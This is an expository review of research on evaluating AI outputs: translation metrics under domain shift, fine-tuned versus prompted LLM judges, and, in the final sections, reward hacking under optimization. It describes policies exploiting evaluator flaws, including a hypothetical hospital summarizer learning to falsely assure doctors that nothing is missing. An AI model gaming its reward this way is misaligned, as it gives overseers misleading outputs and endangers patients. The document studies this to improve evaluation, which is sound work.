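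GEMBA complicates the explanation because its gain disappeared completely even though it prompts a general OpenAI model that nobody had fine-tuned on WMT ratings for this purpose. Zouhar and colleagues could not tell why, because OpenAI had not published the model's training data. The model is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current LLM judges, but it shows that a prompted evaluator can also fail in a new domain.

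### How firm the result is

The researchers state the method's two assumptions, that the string metrics work equally well in every domain and that tau rises linearly with a metric's real performance. The second makes it meaningful to subtract one tau from another.

The first assumption looks doubtful in the study's data, because BLEU's tau rose from the first domain to the second while TER's fell from 0.140 to 0.100. COMET 2022's gain over BLEU alone therefore falls from 0.170 to 0.056, but its gain over TER alone rises slightly, from 0.164 to 0.169. Averaging three metrics makes the baseline less arbitrary, though the size of the loss still depends on which three are used.

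COMET 2022's lead over BERTScore, which is not a string metric, shrank from 0.088 on the WMT data to 0.042 on the biomedical data. The loss is therefore probably real, though "nearly two-thirds" is a rough figure. The study covers only one unseen domain, and it measures only segment-level agreement because too few systems had entered the biomedical competition to compare system rankings.

Despite the loss, a version of COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text. Its tau was 0.284, compared with 0.267 for the best metric without fine-tuning and 0.213 for BLEU. If ties are ignored, COMET ordered about 64% of pairs correctly and BLEU about 61%. But two other fine-tuned metrics, BLEURT and Cometinho (a smaller version of COMET), did worse than BLEU.

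### Forgetting, the encoder and the ratings

One possible cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses broad abilities during narrow training. If this had happened to COMET, it would have done well on biomedical text early in fine-tuning and worse later. Zouhar and colleagues retrained COMET for up to eight epochs (passes through the data) at each stage.

After one epoch on direct assessments, COMET's tau was 0.324 on the WMT data and 0.282 on the biomedical data. Eight more epochs on MQM scores left the WMT figure almost unchanged at 0.323 and lowered the biomedical figure to 0.270. Most of the gap was already there after the first epoch, so forgetting during later training does not explain COMET's weakness on biomedical text, and stopping sooner would not have helped much.

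Another possibility is that the encoder represents medical language poorly. To test this, the researchers further trained the encoder that COMET and BERTScore share on medical text, including three million lines of English and German, then rebuilt both metrics on it. Only BERTScore improved. COMET's problem therefore seems to be what it learns from the ratings. This suggests that starting from a medical language model will not make an evaluator good at medical text if all its quality ratings still come from news.

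*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what a metric can wrongly learn from ratings. The team trained a version of COMET with the year of each WMT competition written in front of the translation, as a stand-in for a domain. The average human score was 0.721 for translations from 2019 and 0.749 for those from 2021. The team then scored one set of test translations repeatedly, changing only the year. The average was 0.737 with "2019" and 0.749 with "2021". COMET had partly learned how good translations labeled with each year usually were, and this affected how it scored individual translations.

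The setup is artificial, and real domains do not come with labels. A bias of this kind would also shift all the scores in a domain together, which would not change their order or lower tau. The bias would matter to a company that uses a fixed threshold, for example one that sends every translation scoring below 0.8 to a human editor. It could send editors too many medical texts and too few news articles, or the reverse.

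### What the first 1,000 labels bring

COMET improves on biomedical text when biomedical ratings are added to its training data. Zouhar and colleagues varied the number of ratings they added and averaged the results of eight training runs.

| Biomedical labels | Tau on biomedical test | Pairs in the human order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.287 | 64.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.313 | 65.7% |
| 6,000 | 0.328 | 66.4% |

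The first 1,000 labels raise tau by 0.026, about 63% of the total gain of 0.041. The next 5,000 add 0.015, or 0.003 per thousand, so the average gain per label is almost nine times as large in the first batch.

Expert labels are expensive. In a later study of English-to-Russian translation, *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) estimated that having one expert annotate 10,000 segments costs about $48,920. The biomedical labels may have cost less, since the study's annotation scheme is more detailed than MQM and the biomedical linguists may have worked faster. At the study's price, the first 1,000 labels would cost about $4,900 and the next 5,000 about $24,500. Adding those 5,000 would help the metric rank fewer than one additional pair in a hundred correctly.

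The curve probably overstates the benefit of adaptation a little. The researchers kept whole documents together when they split the data, so no abstract appears in both the training and test sets. But the same 21 systems produced the translations in both sets, and the judgments came from the same annotation project. Some of the gain may come from learning those systems' typical errors or those annotators' habits, and a hospital publisher with a newer translation system would not see that part of the benefit.

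### Adapting quality estimation, and the cost elsewhere

The biomedical label curve measures the benefit of adaptation in the new domain. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026), in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, also measured what happens outside it. The models estimate how much editing a translation needs, without a reference. Their training takes place in three steps:

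1. Train on a large general dataset, in this case about 3.4 million English-to-Italian examples.
2. Continue on a mixture of general and in-domain examples.
3. Finish on in-domain examples only, about 7,000 for each language pair.

Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami enlarged the in-domain data for the second step either by pooling the examples from all four language pairs or by making artificial ones. Each artificial example started with a sentence that already had a human translation. A translation model also translated the sentence, and the label was the edit distance between the two translations.

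The three-step method did better on all four language pairs than the usual approach, which skips the first two steps and fine-tunes a pretrained encoder directly on the in-domain examples. Its best variant raised the Pearson correlation with the true amount of editing from 0.472 to 0.519 for English to German and from 0.292 to 0.366 for English to Chinese. For Romanian to English, where the correlation was already 0.836, the gain was less than 0.01.

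The English-to-German results show the downside of each step. They are for models that used the pooled data and no domain tags in the in-domain test.

| Training | In-domain correlation | Correlation on the general test |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain examples only | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Step 1 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 0.38 | about 0.65 |
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Mixing the two kinds of data improved in-domain agreement without reducing general performance. The last step produced the largest in-domain improvement and all of the general loss. Across the four language pairs, the fully adapted models scored 0.05 to 0.17 lower than the general model on the general test. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami calls the drop small and in most cases acceptable. For the Russian-to-English model, the drop was about a quarter of the general model's correlation, which a company that translates both in-domain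 and general text might not accept.

The general test consists of English-to-Italian text, so the adapted models faced a change of language as well as domain. That probably explains part of the drop to 0.12 in the first row. The comparison still favors starting with broad data, because the three-step model did better than the directly fine-tuned one on both tests.

### WMT25: older metrics return

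Three years after the claim of robustness, the WMT organizers (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reported a very different result in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. They tested metrics and LLM judges on 16 language pairs, and deliberately chose difficult source texts from news, social media, short stories and video transcripts. For the 14 pairs with reference translations, they measured how well each evaluator ranked whole translation systems and how well it ordered different translations of the same segment.

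| Evaluator | Ranking systems | Ordering translations of a segment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4, prompted | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1, compares word vectors | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF, compares characters | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25, fine-tuned | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET 2022, fine-tuned | 0.709 | 0.539 |

Both columns show forms of pairwise accuracy. The first also accounts for how statistically certain each difference between systems is, and the second gives credit when the evaluator and the annotator both call a tie.

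Large general models were best at ranking systems, and metrics that compare the translation with a reference were best on single segments. Fine-tuned metrics were best at neither. MetricX-25 did no better than COMET 2022, despite having a newer and larger base model, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. It also used more recent WMT ratings, up to 2023, while those used by COMET 2022 date from 2017 to 2019.

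The LLM judges' poor results on segments may come partly from ties. A judge that gives several translations the same round number cannot rank them, and the annotators usually did see a difference. The organizers' control metric, which uses only the source text and so gives every translation of a segment the same score, had a segment-level accuracy of 0.193. Ranking whole systems is also easier because random errors average out.

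Too many things changed at once for these results to count as a second demonstration of domain shift. Compared with earlier years, the texts were harder and longer, there were fewer segments per language pair, and the languages were more varied. Lavie and colleagues list all of these as possible reasons and call for more analysis. The developers of some translation systems had also used metrics such as COMET to build them. When the organizers left out the systems likely to have been built this way, COMET's system-level accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, close to chrF's 0.786. Most of COMET's deficit in ranking systems therefore had little to do with unfamiliar text.

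The older metrics also need good references. Their system-level accuracy was about 0.14 to 0.16 lower on language pairs with poor references than on pairs with good ones, while COMET's was 0.04 lower. A company that translates thousands of new product pages has no references for most of them, so it can't use the best segment-level metrics at WMT25, which require references, in its daily work.

### Translations in the wrong language

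A metric can also be applied to kinds of output that were rare in its training data. At WMT25, some translation systems wrote Serbian in the wrong script or produced a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each evaluator detected catastrophic translations, those an annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second annotator reached an F1 score of 86%, Claude 4 reached 73%, COMET 42% and chrF 17%. For Bhojpuri, the figures were 78%, 61%, 30% and 36%, respectively. Although chrF was one of the best metrics for ranking ordinary translations, it was among the worst at detecting Serbian failures.

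The *Pitfalls and Outlooks* paper had already found this weakness in COMET. Zouhar and colleagues replaced Russian translations with Chinese translations of the same English sentences. COMET gave the Chinese text an average score of 0.536, compared with 0.463 for fluent Russian sentences unrelated to the source. COMET apparently rewards the right meaning even in the wrong language, which is reasonable for a measure of meaning but doesn't help a Russian reader. The paper recommends running a language identifier first and scoring any translation in the wrong language as zero, which takes little computation and requires no new ratings.

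### Informal text and missing context

By 2026 the problem extended beyond the contrast between everyday WMT domains and specialist text. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, had language models translate English texts with and without a short instruction about audience and tone. For instance, "I am glad that you agree" might be meant as a sarcastic message between friends. The French translation used the formal "vous" without the instruction, but switched to the casual "tu" and a lighter phrasing when the instruction was included.

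An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, generally preferred the adapted translations, while XCOMET, a later member of the COMET family, often preferred the others. They disagreed this way in 21% to 50% of cases for conversations and social media, depending on the language and the type of text. The rate was closer to 10% for more formal material such as how-to articles.

The judge's ratings of translation quality matched those of native speakers more closely than XCOMET's did. Across five languages, the judge's correlation with the speakers' ratings was 0.73 to 0.87, compared with 0.27 to 0.62 for XCOMET. Each language had only one annotator, so the figures partly reflect that person's taste.

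Merx and colleagues connect the result to the lack of informal text in metrics' training data, but they also point to the rather formal reference translations, which would lower the score of a casual version. The judge also received the instruction and XCOMET did not, so nothing in XCOMET's input indicated that the message was between friends. Training on more ratings of informal text might lead XCOMET to accept "tu" more often, but it would still lack the information needed to tell when "tu" is right. An LLM judge can take that information in its prompt, which is an advantage when the standard changes from one request to the next.

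WMT (2026) also made the quality of a translation in context a primary focus of its 2026 evaluation task. The findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". That is good news for companies that cannot send documents to an outside provider, but competitive results on WMT's texts are the same kind of evidence that proved too optimistic in 2022.

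### Prompted evaluators in 2026

Popov and colleagues compared XCOMET with current general models on 600 English-to-Russian translations from WMT24 and WMT25. Professional linguists had marked the errors in each translation. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 brief instructions and two carefully chosen examples, which several experts had annotated together.

| Evaluator | F1 for finding errors | Correct choice between two translations |
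|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-XXL, fine-tuned | 24.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4, older standard prompt | 31.3% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.4, new prompt and examples | 48.7% | 67.0% |
| Another expert | 45.5% | 75.3% |

With an older prompt, GPT-5.4 was no better than XCOMET at choosing between translations. With the new prompt and examples, it did better than XCOMET, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 74.7% with the same setup. There were only 300 pairs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The gap in finding errors is much larger, and GPT-5.4 matched the expert at it. At least on this task, a few good examples helped these models more than thousands of WMT ratings had helped XCOMET.

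The team then used the same Russian examples for five other language pairs, which had different annotators and a different rating scheme. Examples in the right language brought no substantial improvement on the two pairs where the team tried them. The standard for how much to mark did not carry over. On English to Italian, where the annotators had marked few errors, GPT-5.4 found 60% of them, but only 12% of the passages it marked matched an error in the annotation. A second human annotator found 26% of the errors, and 20% of the passages that annotator marked matched. All the texts came from WMT, so the experiment does not test a new subject area, but it does show that two examples are enough to make a general model adopt one group's strictness and apply it to translations that another group would judge more leniently.

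## Do fine-tuned LLM judges keep their skill outside their training task?

Early fine-tuned judges lost much of their skill when the task changed. Some newer ones keep it, particularly those that reason before giving a verdict and were trained on varied data. If fine-tuning teaches an LLM judge to ignore its prompt, the judge loses an advantage over metrics such as COMET.

A judge may face a new subject, a new grading format or a new criterion. For example, a hospital's judge trained to grade one summary at a time might have to choose between two drafts, or apply a rule about brevity. A judge can handle one of these changes and fail at another.

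### Four early judges on each other's tests

The main evidence on early judges comes from *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), which tested four judges that other teams had fine-tuned from open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to grade a single answer, and Auto-J to do both. Each had come close to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on test data that resembled its training data. Huang and colleagues ran each judge on all four test sets, changing the prompts only as much as each format required.

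The Prometheus test asks for grades, so its column shows a correlation. The other tests ask for a choice between two answers.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.864 |
| Prometheus, grading each answer separately | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | – |
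| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

Prometheus beat GPT-4 on its own test but chose correctly in only 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs. Guessing would do better, so many of its outputs were probably not usable choices. When the researchers had it grade each answer separately and compared the grades, its accuracy rose to 54.2%, closing about half the gap to GPT-4. Equal grades may explain some of the remaining gap.

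The opposite change also hurt performance. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained only on pairs, reached correlations of about 0.4 when grading single answers, compared with 0.636 for GPT-3.5. Auto-J, which was trained on both formats, reached 0.614.

Judges did better on another team's data when the format stayed the same. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM, and Auto-J beat PandaLM by three points. On JudgeLM's test, PandaLM trailed JudgeLM by 16 points. Broader training data may have helped JudgeLM, since its data came from several sets of instructions and 11 models, compared with one set and five models for PandaLM.

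Even on data like their training data, JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J were less accurate than GPT-4. Only Prometheus clearly beat GPT-4, but GPT-4 had written the questions, answers and grades in Prometheus's data. Prometheus's test therefore measures how well a judge reproduces the grading of an earlier version of GPT-4, which Prometheus was trained to do. GPT-4 also labeled JudgeLM's test, while people labeled the PandaLM and Auto-J tests.

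All four judges were trained on single exchanges. On MT-Bench, where conversations have several turns, their accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025) added DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight general model, in the published version of the study. It roughly matched GPT-4 on three of the four judges' tests and trailed it by five points on JudgeLM's. This suggests that GPT-4 is not the only general model that can judge well across different tests.

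### Polished but wrong answers

Huang and colleagues also used LLMBar, which tests whether judges notice that an answer fails to follow the instruction. Its four adversarial sets pair a correct answer with an incorrect one that looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial sets, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 62.0% | 23.1% to 46.8% |
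| PandaLM | 59.0% | 16.5% to 42.6% |
| Auto-J | 70.0% | 20.9% to 46.8% |
| Prometheus | 53.0% | 17.4% to 32.6% |
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 64.2% to 76.6% |

A judge that guessed would be right about half the time. A judge that scores near 20% must be responding to something that usually accompanies the wrong answer, and reversing its verdicts would make it right about 80% of the time. In these sets the cue is probably polish, because the test's creators made the wrong answers more polished than the right ones.

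A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a judge picks the polished, wrong answer in a share s of the pairs and is right with probability p in the rest:

accuracy = (1 − s) × p

JudgeLM scored 23.1% on one adversarial set. If it guessed on the pairs where polish didn't decide the verdict (p = 0.5), polish decided 54% of its verdicts. If it was always right on those pairs (p = 1), polish decided 77%. The calculation assumes that the judge always names a winner. Ties would lower its accuracy even if it had no preference for polish, which may matter for Prometheus because it gives grades, and two answers can get the same grade.

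GPT-4's accuracy also fell, by 17 to 29 points compared with the ordinary pairs. But the fine-tuned judges' problem is much more serious for a lab that trains on the scores, because a policy can learn to write longer and more fluent text far more easily than it can learn to be right.

### Have the judges become classifiers?

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on a single task turns a language model into a task-specific classifier. It learns to assign the labels of one dataset and no longer follows instructions in general.

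To test this, they trained three models on each judge's data. The first two were versions of Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. One wrote its verdict as text, and the other had a new output layer that produced only a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller that cannot hold a conversation. On JudgeLM's test, their accuracy was 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%, respectively. On the Prometheus test, their correlations ranged from 0.826 to 0.846. DeBERTa scored much lower than the others only on Auto-J's test, where many texts were probably too long for it.

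The ability to write text therefore added almost nothing on data like that used in training. The three models also gave similar verdicts. On the Prometheus test, their scores correlated with each other at 0.95 to 0.98, but with GPT-4's at only about 0.63.

Some of that similarity is unsurprising, because models that learn the same labels well will agree. If two evaluators' errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores should be roughly

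correlation(A, B) ≈ correlation(A, labels) × correlation(B, labels)

For the Vicuna classifier and DeBERTa, this gives 0.846 × 0.835, or 0.71, far below the actual 0.977. For the Vicuna classifier and GPT-4, it gives 0.846 × 0.742, or 0.63, almost exactly the actual figure. The trained models therefore deviate from the labels in the same places as each other, but not in the same places as GPT-4.

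This is good evidence that the three models learned the same thing. It does not prove that they learned something shallow, because models that all predicted as well as possible would also agree closely and be wrong only where the labels are noisy. The comparison also uses familiar data and fixed prompts, so Vicuna could behave like DeBERTa there and still be able to follow a new instruction, which DeBERTa cannot do.

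Huang and colleagues rewrote the prompts of Auto-J and Prometheus to ask about one specific quality, such as factual accuracy. The change had little effect on how well the judges detected false statements in answers to questions. Auto-J's accuracy went from 59.6% with its original prompt to 58.3% with the new one, and Prometheus's went from 48.9% to 47.9%. The researchers conclude that both judges had lost their general understanding of instructions. But on SALAD-Bench, a safety test, the new prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%, so Auto-J must still respond to its prompt to some extent.

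JudgeLM and PandaLM provide clearer evidence of lost instruction-following. When told to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict, both kept using their old output format. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. GPT-4's accuracy also fell, from 75.8% to 64.9%, although the paper describes the proprietary models as benefiting from both techniques.

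These tests compare the judges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not with the models the judges were fine-tuned from. Small general models may ignore prompts too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-7B, a general model not fine-tuned as a judge, to decide whether medical answers met criteria from HealthBench. They then used another model to reverse the meaning of each criterion while leaving the answer unchanged. Qwen reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. When they instead kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

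Reversing the criterion should not always change the verdict. For example, an answer that never mentions a drug meets neither "recommends the drug" nor "advises against the drug". The model that wrote the reversed criteria may also have made mistakes. Still, the low rates show that judges without fine-tuning can also give the criterion too little weight.

Ignoring part of the prompt can even be desirable. Laddha and colleagues told small general judges to be strict, lenient or otherwise biased while checking answers against a known solution. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by only 0.08 points across six such instructions, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 10.2 points when it was told to be lenient. To learn whether its judge still follows instructions, a lab should therefore change the prompt in a way that ought to alter the verdict, and run the same test on the model the judge was fine-tuned from.

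The classifier explanation also fits the LLMBar results poorly. A DeBERTa classifier did better than all four judges on every adversarial set, with accuracy from 26.9% to 55.3%, though the paper is unclear about which labels the classifier was trained on. Huang and colleagues suggest that the judges' preference for polished text comes from their original training to write fluently. If so, narrow fine-tuning may not have created that preference but only failed to remove it.

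### A new grading format

Newer experiments isolate the change of format better than the early cross-tests, which also changed the data. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Wu, Kan and colleagues at Meta trained judges on six datasets covering image safety, image quality and how well images match a text description. Every training example was a yes-or-no question about one image. The researchers then asked the judges to choose between two images on two of the criteria from training, safety and match to a description.

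The same base model, Qwen3-VL-30B, was trained with two methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to reproduce the human labels. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for reaching the right verdict after writing out its reasoning. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

| Judge | Is this image safe? | Which image is safer? | Which image fits the text better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
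| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

The safety judge trained with supervised fine-tuning scored about four points higher than the other judge on single images, the format used in training, but 33 points lower on pairs, where it did about as well as guessing. A company choosing between them on single-image agreement alone would have picked the worse judge for pairs.

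With reinforcement learning, the gain on safety transferred to judging pairs, but on matching images to text the model scored only about a point higher than the untrained model. The experiment does not show whether the reward or the written reasoning caused the improvement, because it introduced both together.

A change of format does not always destroy the base model's abilities. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately for six yes-or-no criteria, including safety, correctness and hallucination. For each labeled answer, another model wrote a version with the opposite label, so the single answers and the resulting pairs covered the same questions and criteria. All the tests used single answers.

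| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Average macro-F1 on single answers |
|---|---|
| None | 74.5 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 |
| Both | 90.4 |

Training on single answers raised the score by 13.4 points, compared with 1.4 for training on pairs. The judge trained on pairs kept the base model's ability but carried over little of what it had learned about the criteria. Adding pairs to the single answers still helped, so a lab with data in one format can benefit from creating the other.

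In the same study, the small judge trained on both formats averaged 90.4 on its own criteria, compared with 78.6 for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 76.1 for GPT 5.6, neither of which was given examples. The gap is inflated by one criterion, whether a machine had written the text, on which GPT 5.6 scored 35.9 and the small judge 74.2. Without that criterion, the small judge's lead over GPT 5.6 shrinks from about 14 points to 9.5. The small judge's score of 99.6 on hallucination is so high that it may have learned some telltale feature of the dataset's false answers.

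Other developers avoid the mismatch by training judges on more formats. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines single answers, pairs and longer lists in one training set. This prepares the judge for those formats but doesn't show how it would handle a format left out of training.

### A new criterion

Early judges did poorly when assessing one quality instead of overall merit. On three hallucination tests, Auto-J was 53% to 63% accurate and Prometheus 45% to 51%, compared with 72% to 85% for GPT-4. Prometheus's result is surprising because its developers had trained it on thousands of different written criteria. But the format had also changed, because Prometheus and Auto-J gave grades and Huang and colleagues had to find the best cutoff for converting them to yes or no.

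Essay scoring offers a cleaner test, because the criterion can change while the grading scale stays the same. *When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) used 500 essays by American school students. Human raters had scored each essay on a five-level scale for each of six aspects of critical thinking, such as its use of counterarguments. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the rubrics for four aspects and tested it on the other two, using essays it had not seen. They rotated the rubrics so that each one served as a test.

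| Model | Exact agreement | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untuned | 37.2% | 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned on other rubrics | 39.9% | 0.353 |
| The same, also trained to label traits | 43.6% | 0.403 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 53.2% | 0.450 |

Fine-tuning on four rubrics raised macro-F1 on new ones by 0.131, more than we would expect if the model had only learned to classify essays under the training rubrics. But exact agreement rose by less than three points. Kumar and colleagues explain that the untuned model put most essays into a few common levels, while the tuned model had learned to use the whole scale. Much of the improvement on new rubrics may therefore come from learning how these raters distribute their scores, which would help less if a new rubric came with new raters.

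Performance improved further when the model also labeled simpler traits, such as how clearly an essay links evidence to its claim. These traits matter under several rubrics, so the model can reuse what it learns about them. Human scores for the test essays under the four training rubrics helped even more, raising macro-F1 from 0.353 to 0.431 without the trait labels. Similarly, a hospital that adds a brevity rule for summaries could benefit from its old accuracy ratings if they cover the same kind of summaries.

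GPT-5 still did better on both measures, although it was given no examples of the raters' decisions. A prompted general model is therefore the safer choice for a criterion that changes often, at least compared with a fine-tuned model of this size. The six rubrics all cover critical thinking and come from one dataset. Moving to a different subject, such as factual accuracy, would probably be harder.

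### A new subject

Some judges' accuracy depends heavily on the subject even without fine-tuning for judging. When Laddha and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the correct solution and asked for an immediate verdict, it was 95.9% accurate on mathematics but only 58.7% on general reasoning. For Phi-4 and the Qwen3 models, the gap was 9 to 11 points. Harder questions may explain about ten points of Qwen2.5-7B's gap, which would leave roughly 27 points specific to that model. The researchers suspect that its instruction training included a lot of mathematics, but they did not test this.

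Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across all eight benchmarks rose from 77.5% to 86.6% when it could reason in an answer of up to 8,192 tokens. Bagaria and colleagues tested the same model with reversed criteria, so their results may overstate how often other general judges ignore a criterion. A fine-tuned judge may inherit its base model's weaknesses, so a lab should test the base model on each subject before paying for expert labels.

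Even among proprietary general models, performance varies widely. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (*Lost in Translation*, 2026) asked 22 models to judge answers about images in 25 languages. GPT-5 scored between 80.6% and 82.5% in every language, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 40.8%. Flash-Lite scored only 40.2% in English, so language does not explain its low average. The researchers marked a verdict wrong if their software could not read it, so formatting may explain part of the low score.

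*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a wider comparison of general models and fine-tuned judges. In all four of its benchmarks, the judge chooses between two answers. JudgeBench covers difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, RM-Bench contains answers with subtle differences in content, and PPE covers several languages. The fourth, RewardBench, is the test of reward models described earlier. The fine-tuned judges here specialize in judging, but not in a narrow subject such as medicine.

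| Accuracy (%) | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 57.7 | 78.8 | 65.7 | 38.1 |
| CompassJudger2-7B, fine-tuned judge | 63.4 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general | 63.1 | 84.5 | 73.6 | 41.7 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B, fine-tuned judge | 65.8 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, general, reasons first | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 42.9 |
| JudgePanel-14B, fine-tuned judge, reasons first | 74.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 45.6 |

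PPE scores are all below 50%, probably because ties count as a third possible answer.

Skywork-Critic leads Llama-3.3 by six points on RewardBench, but by less than three on JudgeBench and one on RM-Bench, and trails it slightly on PPE. A lab that looked only at RewardBench would overestimate the benefit of the fine-tuned judge. But CompassJudger2 beats a general model of the same size by 2 to 10 points on all four benchmarks, which suggests that it hasn't become a classifier for one dataset.

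Reasoning seems to matter more than whether a model is general or fine-tuned for judging. DeepSeek-R1-70B has a better average rank than all eight fine-tuned judges from other teams that Qian and colleagues included. Its lead over Skywork-Critic is largest, at nearly 11 points, on RM-Bench, where a judge has to look past superficial similarity. The comparison leaves out the strongest general models of 2026, so it probably understates how well a lab could do with prompting alone.

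JudgePanel's training combines reasoning with broader data. Several large models first judged a pair of answers independently, then discussed any disagreement. Qian and colleagues kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the verdict human users had given. They trained Qwen3-14B to write the whole discussion by itself, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and useful changes of mind. The questions came from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of user conversations, and did not overlap with the benchmarks.

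On RM-Bench, the untrained model scored 72.3%. Training on verdicts alone raised its score to 76.3%, training on the discussions to 83.8%, and reinforcement learning to 87.5%. On RewardBench, the same steps raised the score less, from 86.2% to 91.3%. Further fine-tuning on 200 to 500 examples related to each benchmark added 1 to 3.5 points.

Training a judge on written reasoning does not always help. In the published version of their paper, Huang and colleagues trained JudgeLM on explanations by o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. This lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 78.0% on JudgeLM's test and from 85.6% to 72.4% on SALAD-Bench. But o1-preview had written its explanations to justify scores that were already fixed, whereas JudgePanel's discussions had themselves led to the right verdict. JudgeLM's base model was also much older and weaker than JudgePanel's.

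These results show that a fine-tuned judge can handle new subjects, although Singh and colleagues found that nearly all the judges they tested still lost accuracy on unseen questions. The results do not establish how a judge would perform with a new format or criterion, because every JudgePanel benchmark has the judge pick the better of two answers. A hospital that wants each discharge summary graded on nine attributes would need to test a judge on that task.

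## Does a closer fit to human labels make an evaluator safer to train against?

A closer fit to human labels often makes an evaluator better at picking among a few drafts, but it does not reliably make it safer to train against. In two recent experiments, fine-tuning made evaluators more accurate on held-out tests, yet policies trained against some of them still got worse. In a third, more accurate judges were more robust. The results probably differ because accuracy on a test protects only against the kinds of mistake in that test, and a policy can find others during training.

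### How training multiplies a rare mistake

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as a policy's shift toward outputs that raise the score while real quality falls. Score and quality usually rise together early in training, but strong optimization pushes the policy toward unfamiliar outputs, where superficial features can dominate the score.

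For training with the kind of penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used, theory gives a formula for the ideal result. The optimized policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its score r:

new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β)

As before, β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β allows a larger change. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual reward models for training robots, uses this formula to predict which outcomes training will amplify.

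Suppose 1% of the hospital tool's drafts end by assuring the doctor that nothing is missing, and the evaluator scores those drafts 3 points too high. If all the drafts are otherwise equal and β is 0.5, training multiplies each such draft's weight by e^6, or about 403. Their share rises from 1% to 80%. Yet a random test set of 40 summaries, the number Croxford and colleagues set aside, would have a 67% chance of containing no such drafts.

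The evaluator in this example could be right about all the other drafts. *CriticHack* reports a real case in which a visual reward model's overall accuracy hid errors on the subset of outcomes that optimization amplified. The same mechanism can explain why the policy in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* kept apologizing, and translation systems can exploit a metric in the same way.

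### The 2022 curve for choosing the best of n

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as optimization continues. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a stronger evaluator, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, as a "gold judge" in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of responses labeled by the gold judge, optimized a policy against each one, and scored the results with the gold judge.

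They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimized policy behaves exactly like the starting policy and grows as the two diverge. Its unit is the nat. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

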